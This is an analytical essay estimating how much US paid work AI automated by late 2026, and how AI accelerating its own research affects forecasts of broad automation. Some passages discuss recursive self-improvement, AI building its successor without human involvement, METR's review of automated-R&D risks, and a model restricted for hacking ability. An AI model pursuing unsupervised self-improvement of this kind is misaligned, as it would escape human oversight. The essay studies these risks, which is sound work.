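People have started using AI much faster than they started using computers. By November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's launch, about 41% of American workers were using generative AI for work. According to Arnon, earlier technologies such as personal computers took about ten years to reach that share. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about light use applies to the 41%, but it applies less well to AI companies' revenues, because customers don't pay much for a tool they rarely use. Those revenues have more than quadrupled in each of the last two years. A lag of forty years now looks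 very unlikely for office work, although five or ten years is still plausible for many employers.

### How many firms use AI

Survey estimates of AI adoption from around the end of 2025 range from 18% to 78% because the surveys measure different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three of these surveys, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) gives further results from the one run by the US Census Bureau.

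| Who answered | Period | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms | End of 2025 | 18% use AI in some part of the business |
| Firms, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Workers | November 2025 | 41% use generative AI for work |
| Senior executives | November 2025 | Firms that have adopted AI employ 78% of the labour force |

In the first row, a café with five employees counts as much as a bank with 50,000. Executives may count a pilot project as AI use even if most of their staff have never heard of it, while some workers use chatbots without their employer's knowledge. TechInformed adds that some respondents may exaggerate their use of AI to make a good impression.

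The Census Bureau's figure has risen slowly since then. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that 17% to 20% of firms were using AI between December 2025 and early May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months. Older figures are not comparable because until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and it now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Before the change, adoption had grown by 68% in a year. Adoption is much higher in a survey of Texas firms, two-thirds of which used AI in May 2026, up from 40% two years earlier (Smith, 2026, *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*).

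These percentages don't measure how much work AI does, because a firm that uses AI only to write advertisements still counts as an adopter. Among the adopters in the Census survey, 57% used AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with their tasks, and AI had reduced employment at 2% of firms.

### How much of the work involves AI

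Surveys of workers come closer to measuring the share of work automated, because they can measure how extensively workers use AI. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) summarises a nationally representative survey by Alexander Bick and co-authors. For more than 40% of job tasks, at least a fifth of the workers who perform the task use AI for it. That share reaches half for less than 3% of tasks.

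Every quarter, the same economists also ask workers who used AI in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it (Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*). In 2025 the time saved was 1.6% of all US working hours, according to Vistage, a business site. Workers used AI during about 5.7% of their hours that August. Without AI, the work done in those hours would have taken about 7.3% of all hours, so AI cut the time by roughly 22%. This estimate is close to the 27% saving in Acemoglu's calculation, although it relies on workers' own guesses. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog describes both series as rising steadily.

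Time saved measures automation better than time spent using AI. If AI drafts a letter that would have taken a worker an hour to write, and the worker spends twenty minutes correcting it, AI has saved forty minutes of human work. But some of the time saved comes from people working faster, which is augmentation. The survey also leaves out work that AI does without an employee, such as answering customers at night.

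Anthropic's Economic Index classifies a conversation with Claude as automation if the user delegates the whole task, and as augmentation if the user and Claude work on it together. In September 2025, about half of the conversations in the Claude app were automation. Among businesses that had built Claude into their own software, the figure was 77%. These figures are consistent with Korinek and colleagues' assumption that AI does between half and nine-tenths of its share of the work alone.

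These percentages cover only work that people already do with AI, so a figure of 77% automation is compatible with AI automating a very small share of all work. They also overstate how much human work AI replaces, because some of the delegated work is new. Still, the difference between the two groups suggests that automation will become more common as firms move from chatbots to AI inside their own systems.

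### Young workers in exposed jobs

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks 12 statistical series that should move if AI is causing explosive growth. In May 2026, seven of them gave no evidence of this, three gave mild evidence and two gave strong evidence.

One of the two strong indicators, the share of income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, had been rising for many years before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about AI in particular. Total factor productivity growth shows no break. These series are good tests of Hilton's ceiling of 10% growth, but AI could automate several percent of paid work without changing most of them.

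The clearest sign that AI is affecting jobs is among workers aged 22 to 25. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to compare employment trends in occupations more and less exposed to AI. They allowed for anything that affected a whole firm at once, such as losing a big customer. Employment of young workers fell by 16% in the most exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers was stable. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work.

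Stanford's lab has since extended the series to April 2026. The series follows 25,000 firms. When ChatGPT appeared, these firms employed 4.6 million workers whom the lab could classify.

| Employment growth per year since November 2022 | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ages | +1.1% | +2.0% |
| Ages 22 to 25 | −3.8% | +2.0% |

Over almost three and a half years, the gap for all ages is about 3%. The most exposed group started with 38% of the jobs in the sample, so this gap is equivalent to about 1.1% of all jobs. The gap for young workers is about 18%, but they held only 7.4% of jobs. If they are spread across occupations like everyone else, their gap is equivalent to about 0.5% of all jobs.

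Researchers disagree about whether AI caused the gap, and the Stanford lab lists studies on both sides. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not. Lambert and Schindler also found less hiring of juniors in jobs exposed to AI, but found that exposure to remote work explained it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found the same pattern after leaving out jobs that people can do remotely, so the two results are hard to reconcile. Tucker found that some of the decline may have started before ChatGPT's release. The Budget Lab at Yale looked at workers of all ages and found little relationship between exposure to AI and employment.

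Denmark offers a stronger test because its government registers record everyone's job and pay. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in late 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to the registers. Chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time.

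In a 2026 version of their paper, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in jobs exposed to AI as in the United States, but it was unrelated to whether a worker's firm encouraged the use of AI. If AI were replacing junior staff, the decline should be largest at the firms that use it most.

This is the best evidence against blaming AI, but it could miss some of AI's effect on jobs. Firms that encourage staff to use chatbots are mostly using AI to assist workers rather than replace them. A firm might replace junior staff with an automated system without encouraging anyone to use a chatbot, or it might stop hiring because it expects to need fewer people soon.

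Irwin and Brown (2026) estimate in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. This gap equals a little under 1% of all American jobs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown think higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap, so AI probably accounts for well under 1.5 million of the missing jobs.

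### Freelancers and call centres

Clients can replace freelancers with AI without dismissing anyone, so automation should show up early on freelance platforms. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) cites counts of Upwork projects by the data firm Vollna, in which postings fell in 2025 by 32% for writing, 27% for IT and networking, and 20% for translation. Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was cutting into contracts of $500 or less.

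Some of the decline has other causes. In the first half of 2026, postings for beginners fell by 29.3%, but postings of all kinds fell by 19.1%. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA produced a more careful, smaller estimate by following 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7% after ChatGPT's launch, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Clients also paid less attention to education, work history and ratings, and more to price. They may now see less difference between freelancers because AI helps weaker ones produce acceptable work. If so, that part of the change is augmentation rather than automation.

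AI has also created freelance work. *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study that OpenAI and Upwork published in November 2026, found that clients were asking for AI in more kinds of projects. Fixed-price budgets for AI-related projects were about 52% higher than for similar projects posted in the same month, and hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours in their first 90 days. The hourly rates on offer were only 1.5% higher (Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026)). These are associations, and clients with big projects may simply be more likely to want AI. Both companies also benefit from good news about AI and freelancing. In any case, new work doesn't reduce the share automated.

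Call centres are a good test because companies have used chatbots for customer service for years. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, and the latest fall was the steepest. Before that, it had not fallen year on year in any quarter since at least 2009. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in line with other office jobs until ChatGPT's launch, then stalled or declined while other office jobs kept growing.

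The decline has not reached every country. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing in the Philippines, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, is still expanding. In Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, the economist Torsten Slok argues that AI is fuelling the industry's growth. Revelio Labs found that the decline began in rich countries, so some of the work may have moved abroad rather than to AI. But moving work abroad would not reduce the worldwide total, so AI is the most likely cause of at least some of the decline.

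A 5.3% fall in almost three years is small for an industry as well suited to chatbots as call centres. The chief executive of TaskUs, a large operator, thinks AI agents could cut support costs by 25% to 50%, which would be a much bigger change. But call centres employ well under 1% of the world's workers, so even cuts that large could add only a few tenths of a percentage point to the share of the economy automated.

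### Productivity

Output per hour in American business outside farming grew by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau's first estimate was 2.1%. In the latest quarter alone, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the highest since 2020. Hours worked did not change.

The yearly figure is good but not unusual, since productivity has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since 1947. Growth averaged only 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 and has averaged 2.3% since the end of 2019. But that latest period began three years before ChatGPT was released, so the timing does not suggest that AI caused the improvement.

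AI's effect should be hard to see in the statistics at this stage. The time workers reported saving in 2025 would have raised productivity by at most 1.3% since ChatGPT's launch, or less than half a percentage point a year. Acemoglu estimated a gain of 0.71% over a decade, which AI may have exceeded in three years if workers' reports are right. But the 1.3% figure assumes that workers use all the saved time productively, and most of the gain would come from augmentation rather than automation.

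Workers' share of output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. The fall is consistent with machines taking over work, but profits can also grow for other reasons.

### The share automated at the end of 2026

One rough estimate for the United States starts from the Census survey. About 32% of people work at firms that use AI, and a third of those firms use it to do more than assist workers. So about 11% of people work at firms where AI automates any work. If AI does between 5% and 20% of the work at those firms, the share of all work automated is between 0.5% and 2.2%.

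Estimating from time saved gives a similar result. AI saved workers 1.6% of work hours in 2025, and the share has probably grown since, perhaps to 2% or 3%. If half of that is automation, AI does 1% to 1.5% of paid work by saving workers time, plus whatever it does with no worker involved.

| Method | Share automated in the US | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms that use AI for more than assistance | 0.5% to 2.2% | The amount of work at each firm is a guess |
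| Half of the time saved | 1% to 1.5% | Self-reported, and misses AI working alone |
| Missing jobs in the most exposed occupations | About 1.1% | AI may have caused only part of the gap |
| Missing white-collar jobs | About 0.9% | The same |
| Korinek and colleagues, mid-2026 | About 1% | Could be off by a factor of two or more |

The two estimates based on missing jobs are too high if something other than AI caused part of the gap, but they could also be too low because they exclude people who lost tasks and kept their jobs, which may be the most common result of automation so far.

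A reasonable range for the United States at the end of 2026 is 0.5% to 3%, with a best guess of about 1.5%. This guess is higher than most figures in the table because they rely mainly on data from before the middle of the year, and spending on AI agents has grown quickly since then. If the true figure were above 3%, there should be larger gaps in employment or more firms reporting cuts. A figure below 0.5% would be hard to reconcile with the more than $100 billion a year that businesses spend on AI.

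The worldwide share is probably about half as large, between 0.3% and 1.5%, because poorer countries do less office work and use less AI. The revenue calculation gave 0.4%, near the bottom of this range. From 0.7%, the worldwide share would have to grow by about 23% a year to reach 3% by the end of 2033, or by about 32% a year to reach 5%. AI companies' revenues have recently grown much faster than either rate.

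### Which statistic would show 5% first

The quarterly survey of time saved would probably be the first to show a rise to 5% in the United States, because workers save time as soon as they hand over tasks, whereas employment changes only after managers decide what to do with the staff. A worker who delegates a day's analysis to an agent would report most of a day saved, even if the employer planned no job cuts. The survey figure would have to rise to about three times its 2025 level, too large a change for optimistic guesses to explain. However, it could reach 5% through augmentation alone, so other evidence would be needed to confirm that AI was automating the work.

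ADP's payroll data could provide that within months. If AI did 5% of all paid work, and most of that work was in the most exposed occupations, AI would be doing about 13% of the work in those occupations. Even if employers cut only half as many positions as this would allow, the employment gap would be about 6.5%, about twice today's 3%. A gap that large would have to include experienced workers, because young people hold too few of these jobs to account for it.

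The other statistics would be slower or less clear. The Census Bureau's count of firms using AI could double without AI taking over much work. Freelance postings react early, but they have already fallen by a fifth or more in some categories while the national share automated is still around 1.5%, so a further fall would be weak evidence about the rest of the economy. If the national share rose to 5% over three years, productivity growth would increase by at most about one percentage point a year, which is less than the latest revision to a single quarter's growth, from 3.6% to 4.9%.

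## What it means to leave out AI speeding up its own research

How soon the American share climbs from about 1.5% to 5% depends partly on how fast AI improves, and AI now does some of the work of improving it. Hilton left that process out of his forecast, but he kept two other ways in which AI's success could feed on itself:

| Feedback loop | One turn of the loop | Part of Hilton's forecast? |
| --- | --- | --- |
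| Research | AI helps to build a better AI, which helps more with the next one | No |
| Investment | AI earns money, companies spend it on chips, and the chips run more AI | Yes |
| Production | Machines build more machines, which build still more | Yes |

Some cases are borderline. An AI that designs a better chip is doing research, and the chip speeds up later AI, but Hilton didn't say whether chip design counts as AI research.

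### Growth without automated research

The production loop could transform growth even if people went on doing all the research. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, start from an economy in which machines can do everything that people do:

Y = AK + BL

Y is output, K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are what each machine and each worker produces in a year. Today, extra machines are of limited use without extra people to work with them, but in this economy machines can produce without workers. Once machines produce nearly everything, their number grows at a yearly rate of about sA − d, where s is the share of output that goes into building machines and d is the share of machines that wear out each year. If a machine produces enough in a year to pay for one more (A = 1), s is 20% and d is 10%, the economy grows by 10%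 a year without any new inventions. If inventors also keep raising A, growth accelerates.

Scarce land and minerals would slow this down, but probably not by much. Trammell and Korinek calculate that full automation would still raise long-run growth more than tenfold if 5% of income went to natural resources. They are less sure about automating research alone, which could accelerate growth if many AI researchers can usefully work at once, but growth could stay bounded if something else holds research back.

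So leaving out the research loop doesn't rule out growth above Hilton's 10% ceiling. But the production loop needs machines that can replace people in factories and mines as well as offices, and there will probably be too few capable robots for that by 2033.

### When automated research speeds itself up

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note by Thomas Kwa, describes the research loop with a standard equation:

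S′ = R × S^(1−β)

S is the efficiency of AI software, S′ is how fast S rises, R is research output, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling S then lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. If R is proportional to the number of AI researchers raised to the power α, the growth rate of S, S′/S, is proportional to S^(α−β).

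When α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, the growth rate doubles every time software becomes 32 times as efficient, and progress explodes. When α is 0.3 and β is 0.5, the growth rate halves instead, and the loop dies out. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) work out a more general condition for several kinds of research that speed each other up. For example, progress in software and chips might explode together even if neither would alone.

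METR's guesses imply that α is about 0.1 to 0.35, while β ranges from 0.3 to 1. The ranges barely overlap, so on these guesses software research would probably not keep accelerating by itself, even if AI replaced every researcher. Progress could still be very fast, because companies keep adding chips.

### Ignoring the loop and learning that it never started

"If AI does not speed up its own research" can mean two things, and they give different forecasts. To illustrate with invented numbers, imagine 1,000 equally likely futures, half with fast AI progress and half with slow. AI starts speeding up its own research in 80% of the fast futures and 10% of the slow ones. Without that speedup, broad automation would come by 2033 in 60% of the fast futures and 10% of the slow ones.

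| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All futures | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Broad automation if the loop had no effect | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Futures in which the loop never starts | 100 | 450 | 550 |
| Broad automation in those futures | 60 | 45 | 105 |

A forecaster who ignores the loop keeps all 1,000 futures and works out what would happen in each without the loop's help, which gives 350 out of 1,000, or 35%. If the forecaster instead learns that the loop never started, only 550 futures remain, and the result is 105 out of 550, or 19%. The second figure is lower because the loop's absence is evidence that AI progress was slow, and most of the remaining futures are slow ones.

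Neither figure is the overall chance of broad automation. That chance would be 51% if the loop brought about broad automation in 90% of the 450 futures in which it started.

In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, Hilton meant to ignore the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own research, writing that he would "disregard" it "for the purposes of this forecast". His phrase "absent AI R&D feedback loops", elsewhere in the post, could mean either ignoring the loop or assuming it doesn't happen. He also warned that his picture of a world with superhuman mathematics and little automation was probably a poor all-things-considered conditional forecast.

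This makes the few-percent figure hard to judge. Hilton made no forecast for the case where AI greatly speeds up its own research, so he won't have been wrong if that happens and AI does 30% of paid work by 2033. If it doesn't happen and AI does 3%, he will look right, but partly because AI progress was slow for reasons he didn't give.

### Why checkable skills matter for research

The commenter who estimated that automating research engineering could make AI progress three times faster doubted Hilton's choice to leave this effect out, because AI researchers spend much of their time writing code and running experiments that a program can score. An AI that was superhuman at everything easy to check could do a lot of their coding, along with small experiments whose results might carry over to large models. Hilton expects AI to become superhuman at easy-to-check work first, so his own forecast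 makes it more likely that AI will speed up its own research. He didn't dispute this, and elsewhere in the thread he wrote that "AI R&D might be a different story" from most work in the economy.

If AI progress tripled in speed at the start of 2027, the seven years to the end of 2033 would contain 21 years of progress at the old pace. That could easily overcome a lag in general ability at work that is hard to check, but it would do less to shorten the time customers and regulators take to decide.

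The objection is easier to test now than when Hilton wrote, because AI has become extremely good at mathematics. AI should already be speeding up its own research.

### What OpenAI and METR measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person in the research organisation worked. Before June, the agents had worked less in total than the people.

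The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at market prices, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. Fortune (2026) notes that a few people seem comfortable running many agents, while most use them more hesitantly. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output.

These figures show that researchers use AI a lot, but not how much it speeds up research. An agent might spend a day on something a person would have skipped. Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. By November, agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

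METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the effect on progress itself, drawing on eleven weeks of work with access to the company's internal data. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4.

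METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. But outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, the company put the factor just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

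A doubling matters more than it might seem to, because AI speeds up only part of what goes into a better model. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Models improve through better software and through more computing power for training. If only the software part speeds up, it has to go about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Allowing for uncertainty, the range is 2 to 3.
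2. Better software comes from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by a factor of 2² to 3², or 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the factor today is probably higher still, perhaps 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. That is close to Cotra's estimate, but people's guesses about their own productivity aren't reliable.

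The most important limitation for Hilton's forecast is that these scores come mostly from well-specified tasks. AI models are apparently improving faster than before at work that is easy to check. Broad automation depends on whether they are also improving twice as fast at work that is hard to check, which is unclear.

### Reasons to doubt the doubling

The acceleration may have another cause. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving roughly twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. These models are trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI agents with that acceleration, because agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's acceleration came about a year later and was about the same size, so the same change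 in training could have caused it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits this explanation. It finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably played a part in late 2025. Anthropic's rate should stay roughly constant if nostalgebraist is right and keep rising if AI is the cause, so another year of data should be enough to tell which explanation is correct.

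OpenAI's November figures also look weak for a company that should be getting the same benefits as Anthropic. Grendel1209 (2026) notes in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that researchers' use of AI had risen about 900% since July and that lines of code per person had followed the same trend, while experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. This looks like a bottleneck, but a researcher with better tools might run the same number of more ambitious experiments, so a flat count isn't decisive.

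If AI were making research much faster in general, there should be some public sign of it. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no appreciable acceleration in the public record of algorithmic optimisation as of August, unlike in mathematics. METR called this something of a puzzle, since a simple AI system had improved on the best known answer to all five optimisation problems that its developers tried in January. AI companies keep many of their own improvements secret, which could partly explain the lack of visible acceleration.

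*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a similar gap between tests and daily work. It compares the length of research task that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length predicted from public tests. The predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. This suggests that people remain essential to research for longer than the tests imply, although researchers can still get a lot of help from an agent that does two-hour tasks.

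This evidence makes it likely that AI speeds up research at the leading companies, by anywhere from a modest amount to a doubling. Hilton's critic was right about the direction of the effect. A threefold speed-up is at the top of the range that METR would find unsurprising, and would require more automation of research than the public evidence shows.

### When AI might do nearly all of the research

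Kwa's model, which METR published in February 2026, treats research as many tasks, of which AI can do a fraction *f*. People do only the rest, so each remaining task gets 1/(1−f) times as much of their labour. This makes researchers twice as productive at 50% automation, ten times as productive at 90%, and a hundred times as productive at 99%.

Kwa assumes that AI could do 25% to 50% of research tasks in January 2026. In the typical simulation, that share passes 99% in 2032, and in most simulations research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. The model is conservative in some respects, because it assumes that AI never does quite all of the research and never gets better at choosing what to study than this simple picture allows. Its inputs are educated guesses, and Kwa says he doesn't put much weight on the exact dates. Still, he thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman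 AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

Full automation of research in 2032 would leave employers little time to use the results by the end of 2033, so most of the loop's effect on Hilton's figure would come from earlier partial automation. Cotra's factor of ten would already mean 90% automation in Kwa's terms. At the rates of progress Kwa assumes, AI would reach that level in about 2027 at the earliest, so either AI has moved faster than he assumed or Cotra's estimate is too high.

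Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects full automation sooner. Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, gives a probability of at least 60% that AI will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. He relies on tests of the separate skills involved:

- The best score at reproducing the results of published papers from their code rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.
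- On a task of making a small model's training run faster, Claude's average speed-up rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.
- When AI systems had to fine-tune small models themselves, the best scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions that human researchers had trained.

Clark concludes that AI can automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but that it is unclear how much research it can automate. He thinks automating engineering may be enough, because the field mostly advances by scaling up a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That is plausible for steady progress, but less convincing for a system that has to train an expensive leading model with nobody to notice a bad decision. Clark himself expects AI to train smaller models on its own first. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher,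 still working under human supervision, by March 2028.

### The view that computing power limits research

By contrast, Ege Erdil, the first author of GATE, and some other authors at Epoch AI expect AI to contribute more to growth, and even to its own progress, by doing ordinary work across the economy and earning money for more chips than by doing AI research. Testing an idea about AI means training models, which takes chips, so ten times as many researchers with the same chips would spend much of their time waiting. If they are right, AI speeding up its own research, which Hilton left out, matters less than the feedback loops he kept.

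The strength of this argument depends on how much labour matters relative to computing power. If they matter equally, as Cotra assumes, ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the research output. In Kwa's model, labour's share is between 12% and 35%, and the same increase gives only 1.3 to 2.2 times the output. OpenAI also calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as AI removes other bottlenecks.

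METR's findings are some evidence against the extreme view that computing power tightly limits research. If labour's share were only 12%, it would take about 320 times as much labour to double the pace of software progress, and nobody at Anthropic reports anything close to that. So if AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, the limit can't be that tight. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, goes much further and says a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that the doubling is real, that AI caused it, and that it will compound. The evidence is reasonable for the first assumption, weaker for the second and almost absent for the third.

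### Whether a world without the loop is still possible

AI already helps with AI research, but that help may not lead to an acceleration that keeps building on itself. This makes it harder to test Hilton's forecast by extending recent trends, because some of the progress since late 2025 probably came from the process he excluded.

In the earlier projection for the Remote Labor Index, the best model completes 95% of the projects by early 2029. If half of the assumed pace of improvement came from AI's own contribution to research, removing that contribution would delay the date by two years, to about spring 2031, which is still well before the end of 2033. Leaving it out therefore makes it more likely that AI will automate only a few percent of the economy by 2033, but is not enough by itself to support that estimate.

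The chance of broad automation also depends on why the loop stalls. In the invented example, it falls from 35% to 19% because most futures without the loop are slow ones. If governments banned automated AI research in all 1,000 futures, the loop's absence would not be evidence about the pace of progress, and the chance would return to 35%, provided the ban had no other effects.

Agreed limits on AI doing AI research are easier to imagine than they were in 2025. Brinsa reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and that his first concern was AI's growing part in building its successors. Fortune reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI also wants the law to require AI companies to publish their progress towards self-improving AI. Rules would need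 to distinguish AI that does research from AI that only helps a researcher write code, which is hard when there are three agent-workdays for every human workday.

One of OpenAI's restrictions suggests how companies might respond to a ban on automated research. In August it confined its Astra model to more secure research systems because of the model's possible hacking abilities. In the following week, the affected research used 59.2% less computing power on Astra-class models, and work on other models took up about 85% of what this had freed. A ban on automated research might similarly free chips for serving customers, which would make AI cheaper for employers and automate the economy faster. Limits on training more capable models would instead hold back both research and broad automation. This is the kind of slowdown that Hilton set aside.

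Like a strict slowdown, a catastrophe would lower the forecast by cutting off futures in which AI would otherwise have automated a lot of work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The danger would presumably be greater if AI were rapidly speeding up its own research. In the invented example, if a catastrophe or a strict slowdown prevented broad automation in a fifth of the futures where this speedup would have produced it, the overall chance of broad automation would fall from 51% to 43%. Hilton's 35% would not change, because he ignored both the help and the harm from the speedup.

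## What economists, forecasters and AI researchers expect

Few forecasts assume, as Hilton's does, that AI will not speed up its own research. Most give a single figure for growth or employment that allows for every way AI might develop, and hardly any estimate the share of paid work AI will do by 2033. They are still a useful check on his, because estimates of growth or employment usually imply something about how much work is automated.

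### The Forecasting Research Institute's study

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey of these views. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make better predictions, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Participants took eight hours on average to complete the survey.

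The economists may not be typical of their profession. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts and got 121 usable responses. The participating economists were younger and less cited than the group as a whole, and only two came from the list of famous names. The researchers adjusted for experience and continent, but they couldn't adjust for whether people were interested enough in AI to spend a day on it.

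Participants gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. An ability counted only if AI could match people's cost and reliability, whether or not anyone was using it.

| Scenario | Office work | Robots | Economists' average probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | AI handles half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day | They unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
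| Moderate | AI handles almost all freelance software jobs that take five days | They do dishes as fast as people | 47.4% |
| Rapid | AI surpasses all freelance programmers, paralegals, clerks and customer service agents | They can help in any home or factory | 14.0% |

Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6% and the public gave it 18.1%. The economists' median forecasts for the United States were:

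| | 2024 or 2025 | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | about 59% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | about 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 3.35% | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40% | 62% |

Economists expect AI to improve a great deal but the economy to change rather little. Their most common explanation was that adoption is slow and uneven, as it was for electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of chips and energy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

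The other groups' forecasts were close to the economists'. People working on AI expected the biggest changes, but still forecast growth of only 5.3% and unemployment of 8% in 2050 under the rapid scenario.

The growth figures for 2030 are averages over 2025 to 2029, so they hide any late acceleration. If growth stays at 2.4% until the end of 2027, an average of 3.3% requires about 4.7% in each of the last two years. The economists were also very unsure about the rapid scenario, with a typical 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in 2050. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *'We are driving in the fog'* that more than 200 economists and 16 Nobel laureates called in July for urgent work to find out what AI is doing to the economy.

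### Whether they disagree about AI or about economics

Two economists might give different growth forecasts because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Karger and colleagues tried to separate the two. Each economist had given a middle forecast along with a low and a high one. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to these three numbers, both overall and for the rapid scenario, and worked out what the answers implied for the slow and moderate scenarios combined. They then used the law of total variance:

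Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

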